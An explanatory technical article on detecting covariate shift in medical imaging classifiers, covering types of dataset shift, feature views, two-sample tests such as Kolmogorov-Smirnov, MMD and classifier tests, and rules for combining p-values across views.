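# Detecting covariate shift from multiple feature views

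## What covariate shift is and what a feature view is

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs to a classifier (a program that assigns each input to a class), without a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. "Covariate" is an older statistical word for an input variable. For example, a hospital might train a classifier to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from one scanner, and then buy a second scanner. X-ray images vary with the machine that takes them. *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications* reports that digital detectors typically give better images than older computed-radiography detectors at the same dose, and that mobile machines usually give noisier images than stationary ones because their generators have less power. The pixel values after the purchase therefore follow a different distribution from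 those in the training images, even if the patients and their illnesses are the same as before.

Such differences can be large enough to matter. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system on past images from five British screening services, some of which came from an older X-ray model and some from a newer one by the same maker. The system would have recalled 10.9% of the women imaged on the newer model for further tests, against 6.3% on the older one. The two groups were made up of different women, so the X-ray model may not explain the whole gap. But in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) still found a difference between devices after adjusting for age, breast density, family history and previous surgery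 in a Swiss screening programme. A commercial system scored images from a Philips device about 10 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 100, than images from Siemens or GE devices.

Comparing the classifier's answers with the true diagnoses would reveal problems, but the diagnoses arrive late. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) point out in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* that there is no biopsy result yet when the software reads a mammogram. Kelly and colleagues needed 39 months of follow-up to establish which women had cancer. The hospital has only unlabelled images at first, and most research on detecting shift is about how much one can learn from them.

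### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for the input (the image) and y for its label (pneumonia or not). The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

Each kind of shift is a change in one factor while its partner stays put.

In covariate shift, the input distribution P(x) changes but the conditional distribution P(y|x) does not. A new scanner is the usual hospital example. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as common causes of covariate shift.

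In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. For example, a winter outbreak might double the share of patients with pneumonia, but a lung with pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer. Medical papers call this prevalence shift, and *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) calls it prior probability shift.

In concept shift, P(y|x) changes. For example, the radiology department might adopt a new rule on which faint opacities count as pneumonia, so the same image now gets a different label. Because the images need not change, concept shift can be impossible to detect without labels.

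The literature uses these terms loosely. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions of covariate shift and found that one required P(y|x) to change, while others required it to stay the same. Usage is still inconsistent. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), an expert group at the UK medicines regulator defines "covariate drift" as any change in P(x), which also includes most cases of label shift.

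Researchers also disagree about how to classify a change of scanner. Moreno-Torres and colleagues allow covariate shift only where the input causes the label, as when a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They put medical diagnosis in the opposite group, because the disease causes the symptoms. On their definitions, a new scanner that changes P(x|y) but not P(y) would be a form of concept shift. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) avoid this dispute in *Causality matters in medical imaging* by adding a third variable, the patient's true anatomy, which the image measures imperfectly. A new scanner changes the measurement but not the anatomy. They call this acquisition shift and distinguish it from a change in the patients.

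Most later work on medical images classifies scanner changes as covariate shift anyway. This is defensible only if P(y|x) stays the same, as it does when the new machine merely brightens every image and brightness carries no information about disease. But if the new machine blurs small opacities until they vanish, P(y|x) changes, because a clean-looking image is now more likely to hide early pneumonia than it used to be. Nobody can tell which case applies from unlabelled images alone.

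Label shift raises a similar difficulty, because it nearly always changes P(x) too. The input distribution is a mixture of the class distributions, P(x) = Σ P(x|y) P(y), weighted by the class proportions P(y). Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example with a single input variable. Inputs from class 1 form a bell curve around 2, inputs from class 0 form one around −2, and the training data contain equal numbers of each class. When the model is in use, class 1 rises to 70% of the data, so the right-hand hump in a plot of the inputs grows and the left-hand hump shrinks.

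Now suppose that the change came from the inputs rather than from P(y). Inputs near 2 became more common, while the relation of label to input stayed fixed. The plot of the inputs can be identical to the one under label shift, and the two cases differ only in their labels. For an input at 0, halfway between the humps, the probability of class 1 was 50% in training. It stays at 50% under covariate shift and rises to 70% under label shift. A test that uses only inputs can therefore detect a change but cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift.

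Both kinds of shift can occur at once in a hospital. In *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs*, abnormal images made up 48.4% of the training data and 27.9% of the images at the Vietnamese hospital that used the system. The training images also came from two types of X-ray detector, while the hospital had only one. The F1 score fell from 0.831 to 0.653. This score combines the share of flagged images that are abnormal with the share of abnormal images that the system flags. It is unknown how much each change contributed to the fall, and the radiologists on site also had clinical information that may have affected the labels.

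### Testing for a shift

The hospital needs two sets of data to look for a shift. The reference set comes from the distribution on which the hospital trained or validated the classifier. The deployment batch is a group of recent unlabeled images that the hospital tests together. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) used 2,000 reference images for chest X-rays and batches of 100 to 1,000.

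Detecting shift then means asking whether both sets plausibly come from one distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton frame shift detection this way in *Failing Loudly* (2018), and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) does the same for patient data collected at two times. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Its null hypothesis is that the two distributions are the same, and the alternative is that they differ.

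Two samples always differ a little by luck, so the test needs to know how much difference luck produces. One way to find out is to shuffle. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, took 200 chest X-rays from each side and measured the difference between the two groups. They then pooled all 400 and dealt them at random into two new groups of 200, and repeated this 999 times. If b of the shuffled splits show a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

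p = (1 + b) / (1 + 999)

With b = 49 the p-value is 0.05, and with b = 0 it is 0.001, the smallest that 999 shuffles can give. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It also does not measure the size of the shift, since a big enough batch will give a tiny p-value for a trivial change.

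The hospital picks a cut-off in advance, usually 0.05, and treats any lower p-value as an alarm. The false-alarm rate (type I error) is the probability of an alarm when nothing has shifted, and a valid test keeps it at or below the cut-off. Roschewitz and colleagues measured this rate for their tests by drawing test batches with no shift in them. It was near 5% for most datasets, and somewhat higher on mammograms for the test that compares the classifier's outputs.

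Power is the probability of an alarm when a shift is present. For a given test, it rises with the size of the shift and the number of images. When the same researchers altered the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, their more sensitive detectors caught the change 85% of the time on average with 250 images, and every time with 1,000. A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but also reduces power. A test on a small batch may have little power, in which case the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that there is no shift.

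Covariate shift detection judges a batch of images. Judging whether a single image is unusual is a separate task, called anomaly detection or out-of-distribution detection, and the two can give opposite results. In one of the Roschewitz experiments, the share of women fell from 44% to 25%. Every image in that batch was an ordinary chest X-ray, so a check on single images would not be expected to flag any of them, yet the batch had clearly shifted. Conversely, a check on single images should flag one hand X-ray among 500 chest X-rays, but that image will hardly change the batch average. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) scores the two tasks separately on aerial and satellite images. Its batch detectors generally improved as the batch grew, which doesn't help someone who must decide about one image immediately.

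### Feature views

A chest X-ray at modest resolution has about 50,000 pixels. Comparing distributions over that many variables directly is hard because, as *Failing Loudly* notes, the power of standard tests decays badly as the number of dimensions grows. In practice, a monitor compares some description of each input, and a feature view is one way of describing an input. (Liu and Ziebart also use the phrase, for a method of prediction under covariate shift.) Four kinds of feature view are common.

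The simplest view is a subset of the input's variables. For the X-ray, this could be the pixels of the lung fields or a coarse thumbnail. For a classifier that reads patient records, it could be the blood tests alone. With records, it is common to test every variable separately, as Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt did in a comparison on 21 datasets in *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021). Separate tests can miss a change in how variables relate to each other. Rotalinti and colleagues mention age and obesity, whose relation can change over time with people's habits. If the distributions of age and weight each stay the same, only a view that contains both variables can show this change.

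An encoding is the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image before producing its answer. In the classifiers that Badea and colleagues monitored, the encoding has 1,024 numbers, which they condensed to 64 before testing. The encoding can also come from a network other than the classifier being monitored. Roschewitz and colleagues also tried self-supervised encoders, which are networks that learn to describe images without labels. They argued that a network trained to find pneumonia is unlikely to keep details irrelevant to pneumonia.

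Metadata is what the hospital records alongside the image, such as scanner model, patient age and sex. It is easy to check, and a jump from 40% to 90% in the share of images from one scanner can be detected without a neural network. But metadata covers only what someone thought to record, so it may not reflect a software update that sharpens every image or a rise in pneumonia.

The last view is the classifier's own output, here the predicted probability of pneumonia for each image. A test on outputs is called black-box shift detection (BBSD) because it needs no access to the classifier's inner workings. Such a test would have had a change to detect in a case Rotalinti and colleagues describe, where a software update to mammography equipment tripled the recall rate of an unchanged AI system.

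A view can show only changes in the information it retains. Predicted probabilities retain little information beyond the task. In the chest X-ray experiments of Roschewitz and colleagues, a test on these outputs detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the proportion of women, no more than false alarms alone would produce. An encoding retains far more, but a test on it can miss a change in the share of pneumonia cases because hundreds of its numbers are unrelated to pneumonia. The predicted probabilities reflect that change directly.

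### Three kinds of evidence

Knowledge of these tests comes from mathematics, controlled experiments and records of classifiers in use. Considering them in that order helps because each source supplies something the previous one lacks.

Badea and colleagues prove that if the last layer of a classifier computes its outputs from an encoding h as Wh + b, then any change δ to the encoding with Wδ = 0 leaves every output unchanged, so no test on the outputs can detect it. The proof does not show whether a real scanner produces changes like δ. Proofs also depend on assumptions that can fail in practice. The shuffling test relies on the images being independent of one another, but one mammography exam usually yields four images of the same woman. Roschewitz and colleagues had to shuffle whole exams, since shuffling single images would have raised the false-alarm rate.

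In a controlled experiment, researchers impose the shift themselves, so they know the right answer and can count hits and misses over many repetitions. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens did this with retinal photographs in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. They altered image quality and the mix of patients by sex, ethnicity and other illnesses, and varied the test batch from 10 to 500 images. Only this kind of experiment can measure power or compare views fairly, but it cannot show how often such shifts happen in practice or whether an artificial shift resembles a real one. Badea and colleagues, who blurred, rotated and darkened their X-rays, say they do not claim to reproduce what happens in any particular hospital.

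Records of use have the opposite strengths. They can show that shifts occur in practice and how large they get. Kore and colleagues, in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, worked with 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital system took before and after the arrival of COVID-19, a shift that no experimenter designed. Such records are poor evidence of causes, because scanners, patients and working habits tend to change together. They are also poor evidence of a monitor's power to detect shifts, because a shift that nobody notices is never recorded. Research on correcting a classifier after an alarm needs mathematics, experiments and records of use. A correction rests on a mathematical assumption about the kind of shift, experiments test whether it works when the assumption is true, and records help show how it performs in a hospital, where the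 assumption may be false.

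## Tests that compare two samples in a single view

After a feature view turns each image into one or more numbers, the hospital can choose among four two-sample tests that are common in research on shift detection. They differ mainly in how many numbers per image they can handle and how they set the alarm threshold. All four assume that the images are independent.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

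The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test suits a view with a single number per image, such as mean brightness. The empirical distribution function of a sample, F(x), is the share of its values at or below x. It climbs from 0 to 1 as x moves from the darkest image to the brightest. The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_dep(x)|

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, is the largest difference between the shares of the two samples that fall at or below the same value. It can be computed by sorting all the values together and checking the difference at each one. If 40% of reference images but only 28% of deployment images fall at or below some brightness, and no other brightness gives a wider gap, then D = 0.12.

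For large samples of sizes n and m, D signals a shift at the 5% level when it exceeds

1.358 × √((n + m) / (nm))

With 2,000 reference values and 250 deployment values, the square root is 0.067 and the threshold is about 0.091, so a gap of 0.12 raises an alarm. *New Statistical Techniques in the Measurement of the inclusive Top Pair Production* (2014), a particle physics paper, gives the series for the p-value. The first term, 2 exp(−2D²nm/(n + m)), is accurate enough here and equals 0.003. The smaller sample largely determines the threshold. Increasing the reference sample to a million images would lower the threshold only to 0.086, while increasing the deployment sample to 1,000 would lower it to 0.053.

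The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses only the ranks of the values (Viehmann, 2021, *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values for the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*). The same threshold therefore works for brightness, blood pressure or a predicted probability, whatever the shape of the distribution. However, the theory assumes continuous values. Tied values, which are common when ages are recorded in whole years, make the standard threshold too strict.

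The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D records only the largest gap between the two samples' empirical distribution functions, so the test can be weak against a modest difference spread over the whole range. The Cramér-von Mises statistic, which *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests* (2026) discusses alongside it, adds up the squared gaps at all values. *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2011) proves that when the sample sizes are unequal, certain shifts can make the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test less likely to raise an alarm than no shift would, at some cut-offs.

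The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test does not apply directly to data with several dimensions, because the points have no single order from low to high. *Efficient and Stable Multi-Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance* (2025) develops an extension, but monitors more often run one KS test per variable.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole encodings at once. It uses a kernel, a function k(a, b) that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖²/2γ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets how quickly it falls.

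Each kernel has a family of functions of the input. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between a function's mean under one distribution and its mean under the other, taken over all functions of limited size in that family. With a "characteristic" kernel, such as the Gaussian, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

In practice nobody has to search through functions, because the squared MMD reduces to average similarities. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the unbiased estimator for n reference inputs x and m deployment inputs y:

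MMD² = [1/(n(n−1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(m(m−1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(nm)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out the pairs that match an input with itself. The estimate is the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average similarity within the batch, minus twice the average similarity between the two.

Suppose the reference points are 0 and 1, the deployment points are 2 and 3, and the kernel is exp(−(a − b)²/2). The similarity within each pair is exp(−0.5) = 0.607. The four similarities across the pairs are 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, and their average is 0.222. The estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222, or about 0.77.

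Whether 0.77 is large depends on the values chance would produce without a shift. There is no universal table of these values like the one for the KS test, because their spread depends on both the kernel and the distribution of the data. The usual solution is the shuffling procedure from the previous section, called a permutation test. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) explains that the test is valid because the labels "reference" and "deployment" are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, so shuffling them leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged.

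The four points can form two pairs in only three ways, which give estimates of 0.77, −0.12 and −0.64. Some are negative because an unbiased estimate of a quantity that may be zero must sometimes fall below zero. The real split gives the largest estimate, 0.77, but a random split would match it one time in three, so the p-value is 1/3. Four points split into two pairs can never give a significant result at the 5% level. Samples of equal size need at least four points each to reach that level, and real tests on images use hundreds.

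Larger samples make the computation slow, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size and each shuffle requires a new sum. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) avoids the shuffles by changing the statistic. The new test is hundreds of times faster but loses a factor of about √2 in power. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) keeps the shuffles and approximates the MMD to make it faster to compute.

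### The classifier two-sample test

Another way to compare many variables is to train a second classifier, whose only job is to tell reference images from deployment images. If the two sets come from one distribution, it can do no better than a coin toss on images it was not trained on. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

1. Label every reference image 0 and every deployment image 1.
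2. Shuffle the images and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compare that accuracy with what chance would give.

Without a shift, the number of correct answers among n held-out images follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2. For large n, the accuracy is therefore roughly normal, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n).

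If the classifier labels 116 of 200 held-out images correctly, with 100 images from each source, its accuracy is 0.58. The standard deviation under the null hypothesis is √(1/800) = 0.035, so the result is 2.26 standard deviations above chance. The one-sided p-value is about 0.012, or 0.014 from the exact binomial distribution. The test is one-sided because only accuracy above chance counts as evidence of a shift.

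Accuracy can be misleading when the two sources differ in size. With 2,000 reference images and 250 deployment images, a classifier that labels every image "reference" is right 89% of the time without distinguishing the sources at all. The hospital can draw equal numbers from both sets, or it can give the error rates on the two sources equal weight and move the classifier's cut-off accordingly, as *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) recommends.

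Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the approximate power. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε and the false-alarm rate is α, then

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

where Φ is the normal distribution function and z is its 1 − α quantile, 1.645 for α = 0.05. A true accuracy of 58% gives a power of 73% with 200 held-out images. At 54% the power is only 30%, and it takes 800 images to get back to 73%. The formula also shows the cost of splitting the data. More training images should raise ε, but they leave fewer images for the test.

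This is one of two drawbacks that *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists. The other is that accuracy is a coarse statistic, since it counts a barely correct guess the same as a certain one. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the predicted probabilities instead. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of images from each batch gives an image a probability p of coming from the deployment batch, then p/(1 − p) estimates the density ratio, which is how much more likely the image is under the deployment distribution than under the other. A test on these values approximates the likelihood-ratio test, which is the most powerful test when both distributions are known.

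The classifier uses up some of the data for training, but it learns by itself which features differ. In one experiment by Lopez-Paz and Oquab, a network with a single hidden layer of 20 units distinguished conference papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning in every trial, while an MMD test did so in 91% of trials. When the data are images, those the classifier labels most confidently also show where the difference lies. On X-rays, the difference may be a text marker that the new scanner prints in a corner, which changes P(x) but is of no medical interest.

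### Black-box shift detection

In black-box shift detection (BBSD), the hospital runs its deployed classifier on both sets of images and applies one KS test to the predicted probabilities for each class. Ten classes give ten p-values, which need a correction for multiple testing. With two classes, each probability is 1 minus the other, so both tests give the same D and one is enough. The reference images should not come from the classifier's training data, because classifiers tend to be more confident on images they were trained on.

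The method began as a by-product of estimating label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier that flags 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January, and try to work out the true rate in January. Under label shift, the images within each class follow the same distribution as before, so the classifier's error rates within each class also stay the same. If ŷ is the predicted class, p the distribution in training and q the distribution in use, then

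q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y)

The only unknown is q(y), the new class proportions. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. When 10% of patients have pneumonia, it flags 17% of all patients. If the flagged share later rises to 24%, the new rate of pneumonia is (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 20%. With more classes, the same calculation requires inverting the confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class receives each prediction. The matrix cannot be inverted if the classifier cannot tell some classes apart. The method also requires the training data to contain every class that occurs in use.

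Lipton and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the class proportions are unchanged if and only if the distribution of predicted classes is unchanged. A simple test on the classifier's outputs can then replace a difficult test on the images. They tried this on handwritten digits, with 20,000 images in each set, after removing some of the fives from the training and validation data. They ran a single KS test on the classifier's output rather than one per class. With half of the fives removed, this test had more power than a kernel test on the images themselves and came close to a test that used the true labels. Its power rose with further training of the classifier.

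Under label shift in a two-class problem, the true KS gap in the outputs equals the change in prevalence times the largest gap between the output distributions of the two classes, so a classifier that separates the classes better makes the shift easier to detect. In the pneumonia example, if the widest gap at any cut-off is 80% against 10%, the rise in prevalence from 10% to 20% produces a KS gap of 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07. That is above the 0.053 needed with 1,000 images but below the 0.091 needed with 250, so one batch of 250 would probably miss a doubling of pneumonia. Even a perfect classifier would only raise the gap to 0.10.

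BBSD can also detect changes in P(x) without the label-shift assumption. The classifier is a fixed function of the image, so the distribution of its outputs can change only if P(x) does. But P(x) can change without affecting that distribution, and BBSD would miss such a change.

### Why power falls as dimension grows

Besides their link to the labels, the outputs have the advantage of being few. Kernel tests can lose power in high dimensions because they have to tell the MMD apart from zero, and the MMD itself can shrink as dimensions are added. For a time, many researchers believed that these tests worked well in high dimensions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) traces this belief partly to the true result that the error in estimating the MMD does not grow with the number of dimensions.

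Whether a test's power shrinks as dimensions are added depends on how the shift changes with them. Reddi and colleagues propose holding the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence constant. This is the average logarithm of the density ratio, and it determines how hard two distributions are to tell apart in principle. For example, if two Gaussian clouds have unit variance in every direction and centres one unit apart along the first axis, each extra dimension adds only noise and the divergence stays at 1/2. Some earlier simulations instead moved the centre by one unit along every axis. The divergence then grows in proportion to the dimension, which makes the problem easier and hides the loss of power.

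A common rule sets the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of points, which for these clouds grows like √d in d dimensions. For centres μ₁ and μ₂ and variance σ², the squared MMD is then approximately

MMD² ≈ ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (σ²(d + 2)e)

where e is 2.718. For centres one unit apart this gives about 0.03 in 10 dimensions, 0.004 in 100 and 0.0004 in 1,000. If the bandwidth grows more slowly than √d, the MMD falls exponentially. The intuition is that the distance between two images adds up differences over all coordinates, so the one that changed contributes less and less to it.

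In Reddi and colleagues' simulations, power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried. The median rule was the best choice for Gaussian data but not for Laplace data, which have heavier tails. They describe their results as a first step and leave a complete theory to later work. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) still called the behaviour of such tests in high dimensions largely unexplored. It reports that, similarly, a test of whether two sets of variables are related has almost no power in high dimensions when the relation is nonlinear and leaves the individual variables uncorrelated.

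The classifier test also loses power as the number of variables grows. Its power formula does not include dimension, but the classifier needs more training images to find a difference among more variables, so ε is smaller for a given amount of data. Condensing an encoding before testing it, as Badea and colleagues did, can therefore increase power, but only for shifts that the reduction preserves.

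### Learned kernels

A Gaussian kernel treats every direction and every region of the input space alike. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, train a neural network φ to describe the inputs and build a kernel on its output:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y)

Here κ and q are Gaussian kernels, q acts on the original inputs, and ε is a small positive number. The term with ε keeps the kernel characteristic even if the network discards information, so the test will still detect any difference if the sample is large enough.

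The training goal follows from the power of the MMD test. With n inputs in each sample and a rejection threshold r for n times the estimate, the power is approximately

Φ( √n MMD²/σ − r/(√n σ) )

where σ describes the spread of the estimate when there is a shift. The first term dominates for large n, so Liu and colleagues choose the network that maximises MMD²/σ. Maximising the MMD alone would be a mistake, because multiplying a kernel by 100 raises the MMD and leaves the test exactly as it was.

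The network must be trained on one part of the data and the permutation test run on another, or the kernel would fit chance differences between the two samples and raise the false-alarm rate. The table shows how often three of the tests detected a real difference at the 5% level. The Gaussian kernel had an optimised bandwidth, and the classifier test used accuracy as its statistic.

| Comparison | Size of each sample | Gaussian kernel | Classifier test | Learned kernel |
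|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generated handwritten digits | 200 | 19% | 19% | 56% |
| Real and generated handwritten digits | 400 | 36% | 65% | 99.6% |
| Particle collisions with and without a Higgs boson | 1,000 | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| Particle collisions with and without a Higgs boson | 5,000 | 66% | 59% | 70% |
| Old and new test photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1) | 1,031 | 32% | 45% | 74% |

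The gain is large for images and small for the collisions, which have only four variables. On the collisions, the learned kernel was not significantly better than the Gaussian one. The photographs are the closest case to shift detection in practice. Other researchers collected CIFAR-10.1 to imitate the test set of CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, but image classifiers are markedly less accurate on the new images. These researchers suspected a shift, but their test, which resembled the accuracy-based classifier test, found none. The learned kernel's results suggest that their test lacked power.

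Liu and colleagues also show that the classifier test is nearly a special case of the MMD test. With a kernel that records only which side of the decision boundary two inputs fall on, the MMD equals the accuracy minus 1/2, so the accuracy of 0.58 above corresponds to an MMD of 0.08. The learned kernel differs in that it makes a richer comparison and is trained to maximise power. When they trained the same deep kernel to classify instead, its average power over four datasets fell from 76% to 60%.

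The main drawback is the amount of data needed for training. A hospital with a batch of 250 images might have to train on half of them. An encoding from an existing network needs no deployment images for training, but it works only if the features learned for another task also reflect the shift. Running time is a lesser concern, since the learned kernel took about as long as the classifier test in these experiments.

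### Statistical significance and the size of a shift

The power of each of these tests approaches 1 as the sample grows. In the formula for the MMD test, √n multiplies MMD²/σ, so the test will eventually detect any difference above zero. With 100,000 images on each side, the KS threshold is 0.006, and a change of less than one percentage point in the share of dark images is enough to exceed it. A classifier test with 6,800 held-out images is significant at an accuracy of 51%.

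Real data nearly always differ slightly, and the KS test detects smaller differences as samples grow. If a hospital moves from weekly batches of 250 images to yearly batches of 13,000, and keeps the same 2,000 reference images, its KS threshold falls from 0.091 to 0.033. It may then get more alarms even though its scanners and patients haven't changed.

A monitor should report the size of the shift as well as the p-value. The KS statistic can be read as a difference between two proportions, and the accuracy of a classifier test shows how easily the two samples can be told apart. The MMD is harder to interpret because its values are not comparable across kernels. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* instead compares kernels by the power of their permutation tests.

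In *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022) report an estimate of the KL divergence next to each permutation p-value. They train a classifier to separate the two sources, convert its predicted probabilities into density ratios and average the logarithms over held-out deployment data. With equal numbers from both sources, a predicted probability of 0.6 means a density ratio of 1.5 and contributes 0.41 to the average. If deployment labels are available, the divergence between the joint distributions splits exactly into a part for P(x) and a part for P(y|x), so covariate shift and concept shift can be measured on the same scale. A weak classifier will miss part of the difference between the sources.

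With such a measure, the hospital can decide in advance to ignore shifts below a certain size. It cannot set that limit from the measure alone, because a small change confined to images of early pneumonia may affect diagnoses even if a large change in brightness affects none.

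## How evidence from several views is combined

A hospital that monitors image brightness, patient age, an encoding and the classifier's outputs gets a p-value from each view but has to make a single decision. A poor rule for combining the p-values can cause more false alarms or hide a strong signal from one view. No rule can help if only the relation between views has shifted, because tests of each view separately can't detect that change.

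### Separate tests and joint tests

Suppose the hospital records the brightness and contrast of every X-ray and rescales both to standard normal features. In the training images, the two are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. After a software update they become uncorrelated, but each still follows a standard normal distribution. A KS test on either feature alone then compares two identical distributions, so it will raise alarms only at its false-alarm rate, however many images the hospital collects.

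A test on the product of the two features finds the change easily. For jointly normal features with correlation ρ, the product has mean ρ and variance 1 + ρ². The mean therefore falls from 0.8 to 0 and the variance from 1.64 to 1. With 100 images on each side,

z = 0.8 / √(1.64/100 + 1/100) = 4.9

Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in a million comparisons.

The product works here because it happens to be the right combination. An encoding condensed to 64 numbers contains 2,016 pairs, and checking all of them may still not be enough, because the joint distribution of three features can change while the distribution of every pair stays the same. For example, three fair coins could start to show an odd number of heads on every toss, although any two of them would still look independent. An MMD test with a characteristic kernel, applied to all the features at once,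 can detect any such change if the sample is large enough. But it loses power in high dimensions, so a KS test on brightness alone will usually do better when only brightness has changed.

### A view can hide a shift but cannot create one

As with the classifier's outputs in BBSD, the distribution of any view v(x) can change only if the distribution of x does. The images whose view falls in a set A are themselves a set of inputs, so the largest gap between reference and deployment shares cannot be greater for the view than for the input. The same is true of the KL divergence. In the correlation example, the divergence of the training distribution from the deployment distribution is −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51 for the pair of features and 0 for each feature alone.

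A true alarm in any view means that the input has changed. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that it has not. This rule has two limits in practice. Metadata such as patient age come from the patient's record, not the pixels, so an alarm on age does not show that the images have changed. The hospital must also keep an encoder's training images out of the reference set, for the same reason as with a classifier.

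*Failing Loudly* notes that it is trivial to construct shifts that a reduced description misses, but speculates that they are very rare unless someone causes them deliberately. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, study the deliberate case, in which an attacker who controls one sensor in a network replays its readings from an earlier day. The sensor's own distribution looks normal, but its readings no longer agree with those of its neighbours. Similar shifts can happen by accident. If a faulty database join attached each patient's age to someone else's X-ray, the separate distributions of ages and images would be unchanged.

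### Merging p-values

Even if the shift shows up in separate views, the hospital cannot raise an alarm whenever any p-value falls below 0.05, because five independent tests would then give a false alarm 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23). Suppose the p-values for one batch are 0.20 for brightness, 0.35 for age, 0.08 for the encoding, 0.60 for sex and 0.004 for the predicted probability of pneumonia. Several rules combine these into one p-value.

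The Bonferroni rule multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, K. With five tests and a smallest p-value of 0.004, this gives 0.02. If there is no shift, each p-value has at most an α/K chance of falling below α/K, so the chance that at least one does is at most the sum of these chances, α. This holds even if the tests are dependent. *Failing Loudly* uses Bonferroni for that reason when it runs one KS test on each number in an encoding, and Roschewitz and colleagues use it to combine a test on encodings with a test on outputs.

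Fisher's rule adds up the logarithms of the p-values. If the K tests are independent and nothing has shifted, −2 Σ ln pᵢ follows a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom. Here the statistic is 22.4, which gives p = 0.013 with 10 degrees of freedom. This p-value is not valid for the hospital because all five views describe the same patients, so the tests can't be assumed independent. If the five views were identical, Fisher's rule at the 5% level would raise an alarm whenever their common p-value was below 0.16, giving a false-alarm rate of 16%.

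The plain average of several p-values is not a p-value either. Let p₁ be uniform between 0 and 1, as it should be without a shift. Let p₂ = 0.1 − p₁ when p₁ is below 0.1, and p₂ = p₁ otherwise. Then p₂ is also uniform, but the average is 0.05 or less 10% of the time. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, recall an older result that doubling the average always fixes this, and that no smaller factor works in general. Twice the average is 0.49 in the hospital's example.

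Vovk and Wang extend the idea to other kinds of mean. Multiplying the geometric mean of the p-values by e = 2.718 always gives a valid p-value, and for five tests the exact factor is 2.70. The harmonic mean, K / Σ(1/pᵢ), must be multiplied by a factor that grows roughly with the logarithm of K, the number of tests. For five tests, their formula gives a factor of 3.56. The harmonic mean of the hospital's p-values is 0.018, so the valid combined p-value is 0.066. Without the factor, some patterns of dependence would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 18%.

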